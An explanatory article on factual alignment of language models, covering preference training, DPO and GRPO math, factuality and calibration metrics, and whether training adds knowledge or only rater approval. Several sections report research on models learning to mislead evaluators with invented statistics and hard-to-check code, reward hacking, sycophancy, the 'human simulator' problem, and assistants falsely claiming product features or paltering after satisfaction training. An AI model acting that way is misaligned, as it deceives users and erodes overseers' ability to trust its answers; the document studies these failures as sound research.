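# Training language models to be factual with preference data and checked answers, and whether they learn facts or only what raters approve

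## What factual alignment tries to change in a model

A large language model is a program that generates text, and some of that text is false. Factual alignment is further training that rewards the model for true statements or penalises it for false ones. The rewards and penalties can be based on ranked pairs of answers, automatic fact checks, or questions with known answers. In each case, a rater, which can be a person or a program, judges the model's answers. Raters make mistakes and sometimes reward qualities that have little to do with truth, so training can raise a model's factuality score without teaching it any new facts.

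### From predicting text to answering questions

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Nobody labels sentences true or false. Facts enter the weights because they make text easier to predict. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, John McCain and the calendar. It has the fact, but it is continuing a document rather than answering a question.

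Pretraining also leads models to state falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise statistically when a model cannot distinguish a fact from a plausible alternative. A model that imitates its training text accurately can also repeat the misconceptions in it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people share. Developers may want the model to know about the misconception, but they do not want the model to assert it in half of its answers about the topic.

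Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text to prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by other models. For the 2006 question, an example might contain the question and one sentence naming Bush. Enough of these examples turn a program that continues documents into one that replies. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same Llama base, answers Lambert's prompt in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. The base model had already given Bush's name. Tülu 3 had been through the later training stages as well as supervised fine-tuning, so its answer shows their combined effect.

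In preference training, a rater compares two whole answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, which makes a preference pair. Suppose that for the 2006 question answer A is "George W. Bush" and answer B is "George W. Bush, a Republican and former governor of Texas who won re-election in 2004 with 58 per cent of the vote". Bush took just under 51 per cent. A rater who looks up the figure chooses A, but one who likes a full reply and looks nothing up chooses B. The training takes the same form in both cases. Many developers now add checked-answer reinforcement learning, which rewards each answer the model samples according to whether it matches a known correct answer.

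Researchers disagree about how much these later stages can add. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and alignment teaches only a style of reply. Lambert thinks this understates what later training can do, but agrees that a light training recipe mostly draws out what the base model already contains. One of the book's examples is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the later stages. Because that score is an average over many kinds of task, we can't tell from it whether the model learned any new facts.

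### Holding a fact and stating it

Parametric knowledge means the facts a model can produce from its weights, without looking anything up. A model can give a true or false answer whether or not it holds the relevant fact, which gives four cases.

| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The model holds the fact** | Successful recall | Error despite knowledge |
| **The model does not hold it** | Lucky guess | Error from ignorance |

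A model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", which adds one more outcome to each row. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use all six categories in *FAITH*, a factual alignment method, and aim to increase correct answers where the model holds the fact and refusals where it does not.

A model can know a fact and still get it wrong, and this happens often enough to matter. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small open models each question six times and counted a fact as firmly held only if all six answers were right. They then changed the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be entirely factual. Depending on the model and prompt, the models got between 4 and 24 per cent of the firmly held facts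 wrong. Error rates were highest when the prompt opened with a few false answers to other questions.

The two kinds of error also need different remedies. When the same researchers added a further instruction to be accurate at the start of the prompt, it corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and setting, but never more than about 3 per cent of the errors they made from ignorance. Rewording a prompt can't supply a fact the model lacks. To avoid errors from ignorance, a model needs an outside source, more training, or the habit of abstaining.

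All of this depends on what it means for a model to "hold" a fact, and *Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a behavioural one. A model encodes a fact if it supplies the fact in more than half of its gradable attempts when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. It knows the fact only if it also passes four separate questions, two in each direction (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 test facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they did not reason before answering. The facts all came from Wikipedia, which developers have good reason to favour in pretraining, so the encoded share is probably lower for more obscure material.

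*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead defines knowledge by how a model ranks answers. Its measure compares each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and takes the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. A model that scores the correct answer above three of four wrong ones gets 0.75. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a small classifier trained on its internal activations. Scoring with the classifier gave a higher measure of knowledge, with an average relative gain of 40 per cent. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Such facts barely fit the definition of parametric knowledge, since the model can hardly be said to produce them. They are the extreme case of poor access.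 Access is how readily a model produces a fact it holds, measured by how often the correct answer appears in repeated samples.

### How a preference changes the weights

Preference training has to turn "the rater picked B over A" into arithmetic. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x, y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x, y_1)} + e^{r^*(x, y_2)}}$$

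Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $p^*$ is the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, written $y_1 \succ y_2$. In this model, the rater's choices depend on a hidden score, the reward $r^*$. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If answer B has a reward of 2 and answer A a reward of 1, the rater picks B about 73 per cent of the time. The formula does not require $r^*$ to track truth, so if raters tend to prefer fuller answers, fullness raises the reward.

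In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to a collection of preference pairs. They then train the language model on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

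The language model in training is $\pi_\theta$, which gives each answer $y$ a probability for the prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\phi$ for those of the reward model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the model samples. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could move towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward is unreliable.

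Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the ideal solution, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss for training to reduce:

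$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$, the rejected answer is $y_l$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs. The score $s(y)$ is the reward that the two models' probabilities imply for an answer. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so every answer has a score of 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update pushes the chosen answer up relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest on pairs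 whose scores are still in the wrong order. If the rater picked answer B about the 2006 president, the update favours a sentence with a false vote share.

Checked-answer reinforcement learning often uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead estimates this from a group of answers that the model samples for the same question (64 in the original work). Each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method computes $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$, the distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if this value is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers are right and receive 1 while the other six receive 0,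 the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. This matters for factual questions because the method can reinforce the right answer only if the model at least occasionally produces it.

Factual alignment mostly keeps this training setup, but either uses a fact check to choose $y_w$ or rewards the model for matching a known answer.

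### Scoring truth and confidence

Long answers mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found both in 40 per cent of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of people. They therefore break an answer into atomic claims (they call them atomic facts), each carrying one piece of information, and check every claim against a source such as Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Answer B about the 2006 president makes five claims: Bush held the office, was a Republican, had governed Texas, won re-election in 2004, and took 58 per cent of the vote. The evidence supports four of them, so the answer's precision is 0.8. Answer A makes only one claim, which is true, so its precision is 1.0.

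Precision alone favours short answers, and FActScore also leaves out prompts that the model declines. Some later scores add a measure of recall. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, recall is $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ a fixed target, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a target of 20 claims, answer A scores about 0.10 and answer B 0.32, so the answer with the invented vote share now wins. (Such scores have other weaknesses, among them that they credit supported claims with no bearing on the question.)

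A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence can be the probability the model gives its answer, or the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions made with confidence 0.7. If seven are right, the model is calibrated at that level, and if four are right, it is overconfident.

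To sum this up in one number, researchers commonly use expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The method computes expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$, it takes the gap between the share of answers that are right, $\mathrm{acc}$, and the average confidence, $\mathrm{conf}$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers, $|B_m|/n$. If six of ten answers at confidence 0.9 are right, and six of ten at 0.6, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15. A model can have a low ECE without much skill. As Pavlovic points out, a classifier that labels every picture a cat with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of zero on a set where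 seven in ten pictures show cats.

### Four ways to a higher score

A model that does better on a factuality test after training may have gained new knowledge, or it may have better access to facts it already held. If it gained new knowledge, its weights now yield facts that no prompt could have drawn from them before. Developers do not always want post-training to add knowledge. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its models, adopts the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gains of reinforcement learning on factual questions to better access to existing knowledge.

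The model may also have kept the same facts and the same access to them, but become better at signalling uncertainty by abstaining where it would have been wrong. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that facts were stored in nearly the same places before and after post-training, while the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests had changed. This gives some reason to think that behaviour shifts more easily than memory. Finally, the model's answers may have moved closer to what raters approve. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that exploit length and style in this way, which is a form of reward hacking: raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

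All four can produce the same score on, for example, a 100-question test that measures the share of attempted answers a grader marks correct.

| What training changed | True answers | False answers | Declined | Marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| New knowledge | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Better access to old knowledge | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
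| Better signalling of uncertainty | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 of 80 | 50% |
| Closer fit to what the rater approves | 40 | 60 | 0 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

If the model has only learned to suit the rater, the grader passes ten false answers because of how they read, and users are no better off than before. The central question about factual alignment is which of these changes produced a reported gain, and the score does not show this. Counting abstentions would show whether the model declines more often, and a stricter grader would show whether it has only learned to please the rater. Neither check can distinguish new knowledge from better access to knowledge the model already had. That requires evidence of what the model could produce before training.

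## Why human approval is an unreliable measure of truth

A preference pair records which answer the rater chose, but not why. When the subject is unfamiliar or time is short, the rater chooses based on what they can still judge, such as tone, length or agreement with their own beliefs.

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A model has two possible answers to a question, one false and confident, the other true and hedged. The rater spots the error in the false answer 30 per cent of the time. A rater who spots it still picks the false answer in 5 per cent of comparisons, perhaps because it reads better. A rater who misses it picks the confident answer in 80 per cent. Overall,

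$$P(\text{false answer wins}) = 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.575$$

The false answer wins 57.5 per cent of comparisons, so training favours it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.575/0.425)$, or about 0.30. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of the false answer by $\exp(0.30/0.1)$, or about 20. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would then give the false one about 95 per cent of the time.

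If the rater spots a share $s$ of such errors, the false answer wins $0.80 - 0.75s$ of comparisons. That equals one half when $s$ is 0.4, so the rater must spot 40 per cent of the errors for the true answer to win as often as the false one. If a rater who misses the error picks the confident answer only 60 per cent of the time, this threshold falls to about 18 per cent. If the rater does not favour confidence at all, the true answer wins more often as long as the rater spots some errors. Missed errors alone therefore only weaken the training signal, but they can reverse it when raters also like something that false answers tend to have.

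### What raters tend to like

Raters seem to like confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared overall preference scores with separate judgments of specific kinds of error. They found that the scores covered most of what matters in an answer but under-represented factuality. When they varied the assertiveness of model-written answers, it skewed how many factual errors people reported. In the example above, a confident tone could therefore both attract the rater and make the error harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that this training tends to make models express too much confidence in their answers.

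Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the people who labelled the preference datasets used in training were also biased against text expressing uncertainty. Raters can also favour answers that agree with them, since a rater who shares a misconception sees no error in an answer that repeats it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites that work as evidence that people approve flawed answers of this kind.

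A hedge can help people and still make them less likely to approve of an answer. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu, Ballard and Vaughan (2024) had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made participants' own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the engine's answers and their willingness to act on them. If raters reward answers that inspire confidence, training will tend to remove the hedges that helped these participants.

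Whether hedges help people judge an AI system's answers depends on which answers are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59 per cent of a system's wrong turns in a joint task. When the researchers hedged exactly those turns, acceptance fell to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty, only 69 per cent of them fell on wrong turns. Acceptance of the correct turns that were hedged dropped from 87 to 49 per cent, although the fall across all correct turns was not statistically significant. A true but hedged answer, like the one in the worked example, is similar to those hedged correct turns.

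Raters can't rely on tone to spot errors in current models' answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedging.

### Reporting a fact and predicting the rater

If human approval and truth differ, a model could learn to follow either one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera, so the developers want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They train it to answer such questions using cases simple enough for people to judge with confidence.

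Two different models would pass this training. The "direct translator" reports what it has inferred about the room, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that instead. The two give the same answer and earn the same reward on every training case that the person judges correctly.

The same argument applies to ordinary facts. Suppose a model has learned the capitals of France and Australia, but a rater believes that Australia's capital is Sydney. The model will output Paris and Canberra if it gives the answers it has learned, but Paris and Sydney if it gives the answers the rater would believe.

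| | Rater judges correctly (France) | Rater judges wrongly (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports what it knows** | Rewarded | Penalised |
| **Model reports what the rater would believe** | Rewarded | Rewarded |

More questions like the one about France would not help, because both models answer them identically. Questions like the one about Australia favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues accept that human errors in the labels would favour the simulator, but they mostly set such errors aside because they think the problem remains even with perfect labels.

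Training will not necessarily produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent (the process that adjusts the weights) would find a simulator or a model that translates what it already knows into answers. They think it plausible at first sight that translating is the most natural way to answer. They want methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a training method once they can describe one possible case where it fails. Rejecting a method on this basis doesn't show how often it would fail. A simulator must also do the extra work of estimating what the rater believes, but pretraining gives language models a lot of practice at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

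Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. With enough information and ability, the two coincide, so rewarding true answers is a reasonable way to encourage honest ones. Two further results limit this:

- If the rater makes mistakes in training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every sufficiently capable model ends up simulating the rater.
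- If the rater makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or a simulator.

A shared misconception or a taste for confident prose is learnable because it gives a model a pattern to copy, whereas an occasional misclick does not. The theorems assume an idealised model that behaves optimally however its circumstances change, which no real language model does. The second result covers only training methods that have no preference between equally capable models. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that draws on a model's internals, which might provide such a preference. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model under raters of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and then asking in use for the answer an ideal rater would approve.

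### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

In the best-known attempt to observe this problem in practice, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback, without any deliberate effort to make the model deceptive, makes it better at convincing people than at being right. The models were small and are now several generations old, so the numbers don't describe current systems.

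The experiment used two tasks. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests. Both models went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with PPO.

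For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, they first observed that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests. This reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgments.

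Human evaluators then judged 250 questions for each setup, without knowing whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning. The 35 people on the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were mistaken | Wrong outputs approved |
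|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. The last column shows the evaluators' false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The worked example assumes that the rater's ability to spot errors stays fixed, but here it fell. On the reading task, evaluators rejected 53 to 59 per cent of wrong answers before training and only 30 to 35 per cent afterwards. They judged single answers rather than comparing answers, but the drop would take a rater with the preferences in the worked example from above the 40 per cent threshold to below it.

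Lower effort doesn't explain why evaluators made more mistakes on the outputs from after training. They used their full three minutes in both conditions on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training (558 seconds) than on those from before (540 seconds). Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more mistakes on the later outputs.

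The outputs show how this happened. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, but afterwards they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the evaluator rejected a program from before training that passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests, but approved one from after training that passed only 27 per cent.

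As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, rewarding right answers and programs that passed every test. Wrong outputs then misled evaluators far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and evaluators often reported being unsure. Approval alone would therefore have understated the gain in accuracy.

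### The dispute over that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the experiment. They examined the code for the reading task and found that the reward models never received the passage, so these models could only score how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training received a passage cut so short that the answers to 86 to 88 per cent of questions could not be determined. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, as the problem description was cut short in roughly a third of cases.

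They then fixed the Chatbot Arena setup by giving both models the full passage, switching to Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy, which had stayed flat in the original setup, now rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, where chance is 50. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

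The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The critique makes the experiment weak evidence about well-built training systems, but the experiment still shows fairly clearly what happens when neither the model nor the rater has the information needed to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong that incentive is in standard training. They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody yet knows how often the repaired model's remaining errors would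 fool people.

### Satisfaction and votes as rewards

The incentive is stronger when the reward is user satisfaction. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested shopping assistants before and after training on users' satisfaction immediately after the conversation. They varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had a feature the buyer wanted, showed that the product lacked it, or left the matter open. Before training, Llama 3 8B claimed that the feature was present in 12 per cent of cases where its information showed it was absent, and in 21 per cent of cases where the information was missing. After training, those figures were 68 and 85 per cent.

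The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probability it gave each option in a multiple-choice version of the question. These estimates stayed much more accurate than the model's claims. The researchers concluded that the model had become more uncommitted to reporting the truth than confused about it. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues feared. However, the relevant facts were in the prompt, so the experiment does not directly test knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

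Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering harmed buyers' choices nearly twice as much as it had before. A paltering answer can have a factual precision of 1.0, since every claim in it is true.

Public votes raise a similar problem. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict which would score well relative to the comment they answered, then used it to train six open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. When the training prompts came from ordinary chat, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results fit a change in what the models say better than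 a loss of knowledge, though the three Pythia models scored near chance on MMLU to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

The paper's abstract says that factuality fell in all conditions, but the results are more mixed. When the training prompts came from Reddit, TruthfulQA scores fell for the two Falcon models and the Llama model but rose for all three Pythia models. Two of the Pythia models, one about 14 times the size of the other, had almost identical final scores, which might mean that their answers had degenerated rather than become more truthful. The result for ordinary chat is firmer, and shows that a reward learned from votes can lower truthfulness even if the model never trains on the voters' own posts.

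### Giving raters the evidence

One response is to make answers easier to check. WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, searched the web and attached passages to its answers so that human raters could see what each claim rested on. GopherCite, from DeepMind in 2022, supported its answers with exact quotations from its sources. This evidence is meant to help raters spot more of the errors. But raters then judge whether a source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, and the source can be wrong or the quoted passage can mean something different in context.

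In the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators had the passage in front of them but still approved 65 to 70 per cent of the trained models' wrong answers, which suggests that access to evidence is not enough for reliable judgement. Reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes would require about five times normal reading speed, so they had to rely heavily on the model's account of the text. Some models chose real sentences from the passage that appeared to support the wrong answer, so a rater who saved time by checking only the quotation could still be misled.

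In the repaired experiment, where the full passage was available, training against a reward model built from ordinary human preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the model in training and to the reward model at the same time, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed rater. The rater was also a program, which can process a whole passage for every answer, and a person with three minutes can't do that.

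Evidence helps raters only as far as they can understand it. Christiano and colleagues consider giving human raters AI assistants that explain what is going on. They conclude that this widens the range of questions people can judge, but that a model could still learn to predict what the assisted rater would believe. It would then answer wrongly wherever it had learned more than the assistants could explain. This is a serious concern for systems that have learned things no person can verify. It matters much less for a date, a birthplace or an election result, because a rater can catch a confident error by consulting a record that doesn't depend on their opinion. Such facts are difficult to check mostly because someone must look up every claim in thousands of answers, and automatic fact checkers take over that work.

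## Choosing training answers that match what the model already knows

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate a set of target answers. Developers can check that these answers are true, but a true answer can still be a bad one to train on. If the model hasn't already learned the fact, training it to give the answer may teach it to guess.

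Habits from supervised fine-tuning tend to persist through the later stages, because the KL penalty keeps later versions close to the supervised model. Also, if the supervised model never answers "I don't know", raters have no such answers to prefer.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

The best-known version of this argument comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who presented it in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. Berkeley Talks' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* is a recording of the lecture, and The Decoder, an AI news site, published a detailed summary. Schulman describes a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads from this graph. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to answer from the graph.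 If another asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model learns to supply a title that isn't in the graph.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a set of notes on the lecture, Goldberg (2023) describes two possible outcomes in the second case. The model may memorise that one answer, which does little for other questions, or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Goldberg adds that training a model to copy a stronger chatbot's answers has the same problem, and may also teach it to abstain on questions it could have answered. In an earlier post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) made a more general argument that an imitator that knows less than the demonstrator guesses the missing information, then acts as confidently as if it knew it.

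An invented example shows why minimising the training loss can teach a model to guess. Suppose 100 training questions ask for the occupations of people about whom the model knows nothing. The target answer is "actor" for 50 of them, "politician" for 30 and "footballer" for 20. Unless the model memorises individual names, it gets the lowest average loss, 1.03, by giving these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every question. Moving half of the probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss to 1.72, because that is never the target answer. Training therefore teaches the model not to abstain. If it samples answers from these probabilities, it is right 38 per cent of the time, and it words its guesses the same way as answers it knows.

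Readers of Goldberg's notes raised two objections. One pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, supervised models hallucinated less than models with further reinforcement learning, though another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. The other objection was that fine-tuning all the weights might add the missing fact. The notes contain no experiment that settles either point.

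### Experiments with unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model does learn new facts this way. They first measured how well Google's PaLM 2-S base model could answer a large set of short factual questions. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as Unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, as happened for 36 per cent of the questions. The other facts were Highly Known if the most likely answer was right all ten times, Maybe Known if it was right some of the time, and Weakly Known if only the random samples were ever right.

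They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, but its accuracy on other questions had dropped, and it dropped further when more of the training facts were Unknown. A linear fit describes the pattern well:

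$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\mathrm{kn}}$ and $N_{\mathrm{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned. If half the examples are Unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 per cent, and a model that has learned all the examples should score about 36.4 per cent.

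The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. When the researchers trained it only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on Highly Known test questions fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. The base model had answered all of those questions correctly under every prompt, so a lack of knowledge before training can't explain the new errors. Training only on Maybe Known facts gave a higher overall accuracy than training only on Highly Known facts (43.6 against 40.5 per cent) and improved the model's recall of other facts it knew less securely.

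So fine-tuning can add facts, but with drawbacks. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) ran more than 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5 for *From Style to Facts* and found that how easily the model learns facts depends on their format. After training on Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, the model answered only 11 per cent of questions about those events correctly. Question-and-answer pairs worked much better than articles, and numerical facts were harder to teach than categories. Supervised fine-tuning mostly uses question-and-answer pairs, so developers can't assume that unfamiliar facts in the training answers will have no effect on the model.

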